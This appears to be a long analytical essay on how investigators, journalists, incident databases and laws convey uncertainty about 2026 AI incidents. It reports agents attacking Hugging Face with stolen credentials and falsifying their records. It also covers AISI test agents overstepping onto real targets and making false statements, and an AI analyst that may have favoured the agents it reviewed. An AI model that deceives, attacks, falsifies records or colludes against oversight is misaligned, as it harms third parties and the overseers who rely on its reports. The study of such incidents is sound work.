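Wijk and colleagues had two worries about this. The first was bias, as they found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

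The investigators also worried that Sol might deliberately mislead them. Copies of Sol had just cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and reading about this might have encouraged Sol to cooperate again. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

Sol's bias in the agents' favour affects some findings more than others. The count of messages hardly depends on Sol's judgment, because simple text patterns did most of the sorting. The discovery of the falsified records is also fairly safe, since a biased analyst would be more likely to miss such entries than to invent them. The finding most vulnerable to this bias is that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, because it favours the agents and rests on Sol not finding more examples. The investigators warn that their searches could have missed much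 clearer ones.

The bias could also work against the agents. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' projects were, which would make the incident look more alarming than it was. Repeating the most important searches with another company's model would have helped check for both kinds of bias, though models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes.

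### Six claims with labels

*Reasoning transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017) gave a name to much of what the investigators were trying to do. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation whose staff have to decide how far to trust other people's analyses. Reasoning transparency means telling readers what kind of support each claim has and how confident the writer is in it, so that they can decide how much to believe. Muehlhauser complains that many scientific papers include little about how confident their authors are in different claims, and that some cite entire books without page numbers. He makes clear that his advice comes from experience rather than experiments.

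By this standard the METR and Redwood report does well on support and less well on confidence. The table below adds what is missing for six of its claims, using the likelihood terms of the US intelligence agencies. **The ratings are the present author's own, not those of Wijk and colleagues.**

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Likelihood | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents put over 70,000 messages and files on the main board | Verified fact | A copy of the board, sorted mostly by text patterns | Almost certain (95–99%) | High, because others could repeat the count | Signs that agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it |
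| Over 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries | Inference | AI analysts found 96 cases, some of which the investigators describe in detail | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate, because people didn't check every case | A human review of the 96 cases |
| No agent falsified its records extensively by 13 July | Inference from a negative finding | Searches turned up only small, obvious tests | Very likely (80–95%) | Low, because successful falsification might hide itself | A separate record that the agents couldn't reach |
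| Most agents that joined the attack mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Inference, disputed by OpenAI's technical report | AI labels for 100 agents, about 60% of which fit the claim | Likely (55–80%) | Low, because nobody inspected the labels carefully | A human relabelling of a random sample |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from humans | Inference from a negative finding | Searches by GPT-5.6 Sol | Likely (55–80%) | Low, because Sol was also involved in the attack | A repeat search by people and another company's model |
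| OpenAI supplied unredacted transcripts | Inference from OpenAI's assurance | OpenAI's word, and no visible signs of redaction | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate, because a false assurance would be risky for OpenAI but outsiders couldn't check | Direct access to the stored originals |

The second and third claims have the same likelihood but different confidence levels. A human reviewer might find a few mistakes among the 96 cases but would probably not overturn the second claim. One independent record could overturn the third claim, although it is still very likely to be true, because extensive falsification would be surprising when the searches found only crude tests.

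The last claim doesn't fit well into any of the usual types. The investigators didn't verify it, and "inference" suggests they reasoned their way to it, when they mostly had to take OpenAI's word. Reports that depend on a company's cooperation could use an extra label, such as "attested by OpenAI". That label would also apply to several other claims here, including that the company had wiped an earlier message board before restarting its tests in July.

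Others could reasonably choose different ratings. Someone more worried about Sol's bias might give even odds to the claim that agents rarely hid from humans. The last column is harder to argue with and probably more useful. Four of the six claims would become much clearer with a few days of human reading or a record only OpenAI could provide.

### Did OpenAI's terms undercut the investigation?

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021, points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property, and thinks AI companies could allow the same. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who write that as far as they know, the only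 people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

OpenAI's terms could have distorted the report by letting the company keep awkward questions out of scope or remove awkward facts, or by making the investigators reluctant to offend it. To address the first two risks, the investigators listed what they had not been allowed to examine and published their statement about redactions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are.

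Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a report that was too unwelcome might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims about the questions they were asked.

This reply is unusually honest, but readers can't tell which judgment calls it refers to. The pressure probably affected tone and emphasis more than numbers, so the report's praise for OpenAI, including the view that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent", deserves less weight than its findings. Some of those findings were unwelcome to the company. The investigators contradicted its July explanation of the agents' motive and revealed that agents had falsified records, so they probably weren't simply protecting their relationship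 with OpenAI.

The terms also seem to have been looser than in some earlier work. In October 2025 METR published a review of OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. In 2026 OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms and warn readers about important gaps. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and reported new weaknesses in October. This shows that METR could still publish criticism of OpenAI, but also that in August it had future access that it could lose.

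OpenAI's control had its largest effect on how much data the investigators got. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of transcripts but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitations. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting the data would take substantial additional time. It reversed that decision only after the investigators warned in their 7 August draft that the transcripts covered a minority of the agents' activity. Stating the uncertainty openly led to better evidence here, but only because OpenAI chose to respond.

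### What METR wants from deeper investigations

METR had published its own proposed standard on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposal, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises, companies would log all incidents in which agents clearly act against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies in a report that May.

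The proposal makes it possible to compare the access METR wanted with the access it got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Nearly all the relevant transcripts from 7 to 13 July, and only one from before |
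| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests experiments that remove part of the training data and measure whether the behaviour changes. Investigators can only infer a root cause from transcripts, but these experiments would test it. METR wants investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's fixes address the cause. It accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. The six days at OpenAI fit that first stage, but the agreement didn't include a second.

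Access to the main model would probably have helped the investigators most. They could have put it back into similar situations, changed one condition at a time, and checked whether it still tried to attack. For example, they could have told some copies that no scorer would read their transcripts. If those copies had stopped trying to attack Hugging Face, that would have supported the claim about motive much better than AI labels for 100 transcripts did. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible precaution against another attack, but a company could make an exception for investigators working on an isolated system.

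## How news reports and incident databases carry uncertainty

Most people hear about an AI incident from a news story or a database, not from the investigators. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute hedged many of its claims about an incident in its own tests. Several journalists kept these hedges in their stories, but the hedges were often missing from headlines and from parts of the institute's own blog post. Editors of incident databases add words like "reportedly", which mark a statement as somebody's claim but don't show how good the evidence for it is.

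### What the AI Security Institute claimed

UK AISI tests advanced AI models for the UK government. Its *Incident Report* (2026), a blog post of 4 August, describes a hacking challenge that it had run 122 times across seven models. AISI counted 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, in which AI agents went beyond the test on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

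The counts are the best-supported claims in the post, since AISI ran the tests and reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, but they can still mislead. The overall rate of about 8% doesn't describe any of the models well, because agents overstepped in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and none of the 44 with other models. The 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, also weren't 19 separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained activity.

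AISI published a 35-page technical report alongside the post. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, a short post with the same title, quotes some of its main claims, which AISI hedged in ordinary words and not with likelihood terms or confidence levels:

- The attempts failed and, "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted".
- It is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.
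- The agents had targeted "what were, in practice, real people and organisations".

AISI also hedged about the causes. According to *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news story by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the internet access AISI had allowed and the safeguards it had switched off.

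"In practice" is a careful choice of words because it lets AISI state as fact that the targets were real without implying that the agent knew this. "To the best of our knowledge" is less useful because readers can't learn from it how AISI had looked for harm.

### Which hedges survived

AISI's own blog post had already dropped some of the hedges. It changed the "possible" factors to "Several factors contributed" and omitted "in practice". It describes "potentially deceptive behaviours" in one place but states elsewhere that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

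Journalists could quote AISI accurately and still convey very different levels of certainty. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* keeps "potentially deceptive" in the story, but its headline ends with "a heap of deception". The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* has "unprompted" in its headline. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* includes AISI's caveat about what the agent understood, but turns the 19 "actions" into 19 attacks, even though AISI's examples include public messages in which one agent offered to work with others, which are hard to describe as attacks.

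| Claim | With the hedge | Without the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was deceptive | "Potentially deceptive" (AISI's blog post, Scientific American's story) | "Deception emerged" (AISI's blog post), "a heap of deception" (Scientific American's headline) |
| Nobody told the agent to do this | "Without specific prompting" (AISI's blog post) | "Unprompted" (AISI as quoted by Pinsent Masons, The Decoder's headline) |
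| Conditions in the test played a part | "Possible factors" (Pinsent Masons) | "Several factors contributed" (AISI's blog post) |
| The agent knew its targets were real | "We cannot yet be certain" (AISI's blog post, Constellation Research) | Scientific American's story leaves out the question |

"Potentially deceptive" was a poor hedge because it covers two claims with very different support. The agent's false statements under invented identities are a verified fact for anyone who has the transcripts. The claim that it meant to mislead real people is an inference, since it may have thought they were characters in the exercise. AISI could have stated the first claim without a hedge and hedged only the second, so that journalists who dropped the hedge would have misreported less.

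The word "unprompted" is also misleading, because although nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, AISI had told it to solve a hacking challenge and given it internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets.

The faulty prompt can't be the whole cause, because AISI reports that in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed. But the blog post doesn't give the rates of overstepping with and without the faulty prompt, so readers can't judge how much the prompt mattered.

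Headlines generally conveyed uncertainty worst. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* quotes AISI's phrase "potentially harmful activity" in its first paragraph, but the headline has no such qualifier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) is milder, though it also omits that the most serious attempts failed. Scientific American's headline uses the phrase "going rogue", although in the story Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the phrase because it can obscure the human decisions behind the incident.

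Lack of space only partly excuses inaccurate headlines. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* is short and accurate. But a report can preserve a source's caution and still get a fact wrong. The same story repeats AISI's request for "caution and nuance", yet refers to "the 28 July challenge", although the behaviour began on 25 July and AISI noticed the problem on the 28th.

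### "No evidence of harm" in the news

News coverage preserved the hedge about harm better than the other hedges. Scientific American reported that AISI "found no evidence that anyone was harmed", and Pinsent Masons reported that AISI was "not aware" of any harm. "No evidence" is a familiar phrase in journalism, which may have helped.

Neither story explains how good the search was. AISI had reviewed the runs, contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. Transcripts show what an agent sent but not what the recipient did with it, so replies from the people affected matter more than the transcripts. AISI published one week after discovering the incident and doesn't state how many of those people had replied.

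The stories also left out AISI's qualification that some actions had "a limited real-world effect". A member of the public had opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and a diagram from the technical report, which Willison reproduces, indicates that the agent briefly had access to that environment. Whether this counts as harm depends on the definition, but a reader who saw only "no evidence that anyone was harmed" wouldn't know that.

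### What AISI concluded in November

AISI later re-examined what the agent had understood. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. They usually write about what the model "stated" rather than what it believed, which is sensible because anyone with the transcripts can check a statement.

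They present their explanation as an inference, writing that the model "likely" engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, meaning it favoured conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They warn that the evidence comes largely from the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. They call their evidence about the role of training "relatively indirect" and say they lack the information needed for a high-confidence explanation.

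The experiments also suggest that AISI was right in August to leave open whether the agent knew. In simulated reruns, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people. The question may therefore have no single answer.

### One incident, many reports

News stories about AI incidents often end up in the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document and an incident as the editors' short account of the event. When a new article, lawsuit or official response concerns the same event, editors attach it to the existing incident. AISI's November investigation would therefore be another report on the August incident.

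The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) covers AISI's tests and contains four reports: AISI's blog post and articles by Reuters, the Washington Post and the AI publication Transformer. Another incident involving Mythos 5 has 16 reports, according to the database's *Claude Mythos 5* page.

Sixteen reports may be no better evidence than four, because journalists often rely on the same original source. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports raise it to about 98%, since the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability stays at 80%. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid derivative rewrites and to start from a primary document or an independent report. Anyone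 using the database still has to work out how many original sources are behind a record.

A report may also be mostly about something else. The Washington Post's headline in Incident 1633 begins "AI models are breaking out of their cages". Its opening paragraphs concern OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't break out. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were lumping such incidents together despite their different causes.

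### Rules for allegations, dates and corrections

The database records public allegations of harm and doesn't try to settle whether each is true. Atherton and McGregor match the wording of a record to the kind of source behind it. Their rules would apply like this to the invented online shop whose agent deleted customer records:

| What the sources contain | Rule | Possible wording for the shop |
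|---|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | Use "allegedly", "reportedly" or similar | A restaurant allegedly lost 60 orders |
| An admission | State the admitted event directly, but stay cautious about contested causes or harm | The shop's agent deleted 4,180 customer records |
| A formal finding by a court or regulator | State the finding and, where useful, name the body | A regulator found that nobody had approved the deletion |
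| A settlement without an admission | Keep calling the wrongdoing alleged | The shop settled with a restaurant over orders it had allegedly lost |

These rules are good, but the editors didn't follow them closely in Incident 1633. In the record, agents "reportedly" took 19 actions and AISI "reportedly" detected and contained them. The guide would allow the editors to state this as fact, because AISI ran the agents and had admitted all of it. The count came from AISI's own transcripts, but "reportedly", a word Kent also disliked, makes it look as doubtful as a rumour. The description also omits the doubts AISI did have, which were about the causes and what the agent understood.

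Editors should date an incident by the day it happened or, for a connected series, by the earliest identifiable event. If nobody can establish that day, they can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm, and finally the publication date of the main source. Under this rule, AISI's incident should probably have the date 25 July, but the record has 26 July. The editor's note, where editors are meant to explain a surprising date, contains only a link to the technical report. The editor may have had a good reason for choosing 26 July, but readers can't tell whether the date was deliberate or a mistake.

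The most serious problem is in the list of people affected. The description reads "no resulting real-world harm was identified", but below it, under the word "Alleged", the page lists an AI system "which harmed Software developers, Open-source maintainers and GitHub users". The editors probably meant a near miss, because the guide defines this field as "harmed or nearly harmed parties". The page's fixed wording omits "nearly", so someone counting harmed groups in the downloaded structured data could count three for an incident in which nobody had found any harm.

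Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors may not use a system's style or popularity to guess which company built it, and may call a campaign "state-linked" only as far as the source's evidence supports it. When they don't know a name, they use a general class such as "chatbot developers" or leave the name out, because "Unknown" entries clutter the database. These rules keep guesses out, but an empty field could mean that nobody knows the answer or that no editor has looked. The guide lets editors explain such uncertainty in a note, and supplies a sentence for cases where AI involvement rests on one source's word. Notes are optional, but requiring one whenever an important field is empty would be safer.

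If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should revise the record. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. Removal stops the database from repeating a false claim, but a dated retraction on the original page would better serve people who have already cited the record, because they need to know why editors withdrew it.

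### What no editor can find out

Better editing can't remove all the uncertainty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the database's more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes that researchers had applied to some of them. It distinguishes information that is unavailable to the editor, such as a company's private logs, from information that is unattainable because nobody has it.

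Editors have to judge causation because the database includes an event only if an AI system played an important part in it. They must ask whether the harm would have happened without the system. Because nobody can observe that alternative, Paeth and colleagues class the answer as potentially unattainable. Certainty may be unattainable, but investigators can sometimes estimate the answer by rerunning the system. Editors rarely have the logs or access to do this.

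The extent of harm can be just as unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. The date the faulty components came into use is uncertain, and an end date is hard to set because some families lost children to foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or thousands, and the choice would affect any statistics. Severity is hardest to judge for intangible harms, such as harm to political debate, because researchers may be unable to tell whether the harm occurred or was only possible.

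Paeth and colleagues argue that mandatory reporting wouldn't solve all of these problems, since a company may have failed to record the relevant facts or lost them. They have long experience with the database, so their paper is good evidence that these problems exist. But they chose incidents that were hard to handle under the database's rules, so the paper doesn't measure how often the problems occur.

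Of the two schemes, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy is the one that deals with uncertainty directly. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their choice. A later editor can upgrade "potential" to "known" when evidence arrives. At the time of the paper, annotators had covered 188 incidents, at most a quarter of the database. Two levels are crude, since "potential" could mean 10% or 90%, but readers can check each choice against the saved passage and explanation.

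### MIT's test of language models as classifiers

Annotating hundreds of incidents by hand takes a long time. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify each incident from the reports in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents, one from each of seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common.

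The reviewers worked separately, using the same instructions as the models. They rated the severity of ten types of harm, chose a risk level under the EU's AI Act, answered three questions about causes, and picked a broad area and a narrower category of risk. Then they discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of answers, which MIT used to score the models.

For ratings with a natural order, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

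κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because disagreements are squared, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The two experts scored only 0.31 with each other on severity, so their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would produce. They scored 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels. Kappa can be low even when raters often agree, if most of their ratings fall at the same level, but 0.31 is still a reason not to treat one person's severity rating as a fact.

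Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, causes and broad area of risk. They did much worse on the AI Act, where four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less than chance would predict. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every classification.

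This result is promising but weaker than it looks. MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it used to develop them, so the instructions may partly fit the quirks of those cases. It plans to set aside some incidents for testing next time. The sample is also tiny for classifications with one answer per incident, where a model that gets 9 out of 10 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

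The comparison also favours the models. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. They will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. If their discussion always leads to the right answer, a model that is also correct 80% of the time will match that answer in 80% of cases. It will seem to beat the experts although it is no better than either.

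### Confidence in a label

The tracker shows a "classification confidence" for each incident. This can only concern how well a category fits the reports, though readers could easily mistake it for confidence that the event happened. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports and ignore anything else they knew. That was the right design for testing whether models can classify text, but it means that even perfect agreement would not show whether the text is true.

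Experts and models can be confident about how to classify an incident that never happened. All of them would confidently classify a forged news story about a robot breaking a worker's arm as physical injury. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in about 94% of repeated classifications, but a model can consistently misread a story or treat a false one as true.

A good classifier should be almost certain that AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions, because AISI had the transcripts and admitted it. The tracker also records whether the harm was intentional, and the classifier should be unsure of that label because AISI itself couldn't be sure what the agent had understood.

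Both kinds of confidence matter to anyone who uses the labels. If there is a 95% chance that a label fits the report and a 70% chance that the report is right about the relevant facts, the chance that both hold is only about 67%, assuming the two are independent. The problem is worse when a news story drops a hedge. AISI had written "potentially deceptive", but a classifier given only a news story with the word "deception" has no access to that qualification.

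MIT warns on the tracker's page that the reports vary in quality and reliability, and that users should check any trend with further analysis. The warning covers the whole collection, so it doesn't help readers tell a well-documented incident from a rumour. A separate field describing the evidence for each incident would help them do that. For Incident 1633, it could read "Admitted by the operator, which holds the transcripts; no independent review yet".

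## Reporting laws and liability

When a company reports its own AI incident, regulators want to hear early, so EU law allows an incomplete first report. But plaintiffs and state prosecutors may later quote that report in court, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it short. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, California uses some of the company's own disclosures against it, but also attacks the company for confident assurances and for incidents it didn't disclose.

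### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that triages emergency patients. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The system's provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure and ten if someone died. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

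The Article uses three degrees of certainty (established, reasonably likely and suspected) but doesn't assign them probabilities. Suppose triage software gives a patient low priority, the patient dies, and the provider thinks there is a 20% chance that the software contributed. The provider has to report the death because it suspects the software contributed. If the patient had survived with a serious injury, the provider would have to decide whether 20% is a "reasonable likelihood", and two careful companies could disagree.

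The deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can't wait to report until it is sure of the cause. It may file an incomplete first report and a complete one later. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule would protect investigators' ability to rerun the system to test an explanation.

Article 73 doesn't list what a report must contain, so it doesn't itself require the provider to state which degree of certainty led it to report. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The guidance interprets causation broadly. One example is a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

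The Act originally set Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. If those rules are delayed, Article 73 could cover few systems in the meantime.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, deals with uncertainty much better. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a company reports an incident's start and end dates "or best approximations", the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement. If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the report.

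The root cause analysis can wait until after the initial report. Australia's accident investigators similarly publish early facts, then their findings months later. The separation isn't complete, because a "chain of events" that led to an incident already contains claims about causes. The code also calls for information "to the best of their knowledge", a single hedge for the whole report.

Companies that follow the code must file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They must then send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026. If the code covered that incident, the initial report was due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. The code may not have fully covered it, since the model behind most of the attack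 was never for sale. These reports go to regulators, so the public wouldn't necessarily have learned anything sooner.

### California's narrower form

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

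SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood" wording, under which doubt can be enough to require a report. Most of its incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company has to make several difficult inferences before it knows whether it must report. Investigators can have the full transcripts and still be unsure what a model understood, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with Mythos 5. Under California's wording, such doubt can become a reason not to file a report.

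| Rule | Separates facts from inferences? | Asks for likelihood or confidence? | Requires updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 (the Article itself) | No | No, although the duty to report depends on how likely a causal link is | Yes, a complete report must follow an incomplete one |
| EU code of practice | Partly, because the root cause analysis can come later | No, but companies must record what they don't yet know | Yes, at least every four weeks, then a final report |
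| SB 53 | No | No | No, amendments are optional |

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that called an explanation "likely", gave its evidence and later proved wrong would have a good case for the exception. Its statement would be easier to defend as reasonable than the same guess stated as fact.

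### Facts in court, conclusions outside

US law on transport accidents separates facts from conclusions more strictly than any of these forms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes a final report that includes its view of the probable cause. A federal statute bars litigants from using any part of that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from the accident. The Board's regulations allow them to use the factual reports that its investigators write on subjects such as the engines or the weather.

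The bar covers the Board's whole report, including its facts, so whether a statement is barred depends on which document it appears in. Investigators may testify about facts they gathered but may not give expert opinions on the cause.

This arrangement protects the Board much more than it protects the companies. Congress wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits, and a jury might adopt an official finding instead of weighing the evidence. The Board can also name a probable cause that falls short of what a court would require. But a plaintiff suing an airline can give the factual reports to a hired expert, who may reach the same conclusion as the Board.

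Someone investigating an AI incident could also write two documents, but would have trouble deciding what belongs in the factual one. The number of messages on the OpenAI agents' message board is a fact, but the share of agents that "mainly wanted" to understand the test's scorer is an inference, even though it is given as a percentage, because it depends on an AI model's reading of their motives. Including that percentage in the factual report would present an inference to a court as official fact.

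The statute would also be little help in a case like California's, even if Congress extended it to AI, because it covers civil actions for damages and California is seeking penalties, court orders and the return of money.

### A company's own words

Companies that investigate themselves have no such protection. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party's own statement isn't hearsay when an opponent uses it against that party, and California has a similar rule. The statement generally doesn't have to be based on first-hand knowledge. If the online shop whose AI agent deleted customer records writes that the agent "misread" a request, a customer who sues could show that sentence to a jury, even if the engineer who wrote it was guessing.

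A confidence label could help the shop here. If the shop writes "The agent probably misread the request, but we don't have the lookup tool's records," the other side could still use that against it, but the jury would see the doubt along with the claim.

Likelihood terms can also expose the writer to liability. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case has to show that a claim is more likely than not (above 50%). On the scale US intelligence agencies use, "likely" starts at 55%, so a company that writes "our missing approval step likely caused the loss" has stated a probability that meets the civil standard, though a court would still weigh the other evidence. Its lawyers will prefer "may have contributed", which doesn't commit the company to a probability.

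Giving a figure for the whole causal chain, as well as for each link, can reduce this risk. A plaintiff could still quote "likely" for every link between a rushed update and a customer's loss, but the jury would also see the shop's estimate for the whole chain, which could be well below 50%.

The law partly protects the list of fixes in a postmortem. Courts generally don't allow plaintiffs to use later repairs to prove that a company was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off making them. But many federal courts have refused to extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repairs. Plaintiffs can therefore more easily use the section on causes as evidence than the section on fixes, even though candour about uncertainty matters most in the section on causes.

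US rules for reporting problems with medical devices state that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused the event. AI reporting rules could include the same statement. It wouldn't keep a report out of court, but it would make it slightly easier for a company to report a suspected cause before being sure of it.

### Lawyers who advise against writing it down

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what companies do when they fear their reports will end up in court. They interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyber incidents, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Breached companies often put a lawyer in charge of the technical investigation because legal privilege can keep communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for litigation, away from opponents in a lawsuit.

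The interviews indicate that these lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict direct contact between investigators and the client, and limit who inside the company can read the conclusions. They increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. *Lessons Lost* (2023), a related paper by the same researchers and Rainer Böhme, also found that lawyers often advise against writing down the steps needed to prevent a repeat. Its findings come from 69 expert interviews and an online workshop held to check the results.

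In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's 2019 data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court thought the bank would have obtained a very similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also weakened its claim to privilege by sharing the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. Letting more people learn from a report may therefore make it harder to keep the report privileged.

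These interviews are good evidence that the practice exists and of the reasons for it. They can't show how common it is, because the people interviewed weren't a random sample. They also don't measure whether companies without written reports suffer more repeat attacks. The research is about intrusions by outsiders. A company whose own AI agent caused the harm would probably have an even stronger motive to keep its conclusions private, since it couldn't present itself mainly as a victim.

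Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still demand the logs. Privilege does hide the investigator's view of what the logs mean, how sure the investigator is, and which explanations failed. The NTSB's arrangement also keeps conclusions away from juries, but any engineer can still read them.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose making material from an incident response confidential whether or not a lawyer took part, while requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. This seems better for learning than the present system, because investigators could write down their doubts. It would work for accountability only if the required disclosures were detailed enough to replace what plaintiffs now get from leaked or unprotected reports.

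### Three weeks of letters and subpoenas

State officials were already collecting evidence when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes an early August letter in which 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion. The letter was useful whatever the motives behind it, because nobody can check claims about the intrusion against logs that weren't kept.

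The officials' wording was less careful. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, cites news stories and refers to "OpenAI's agent" as a single attacker, but the outside investigators later counted about 700 agents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), published two days before OpenAI's report, announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". It presented this conclusion as fact when the state had just begun its investigation.

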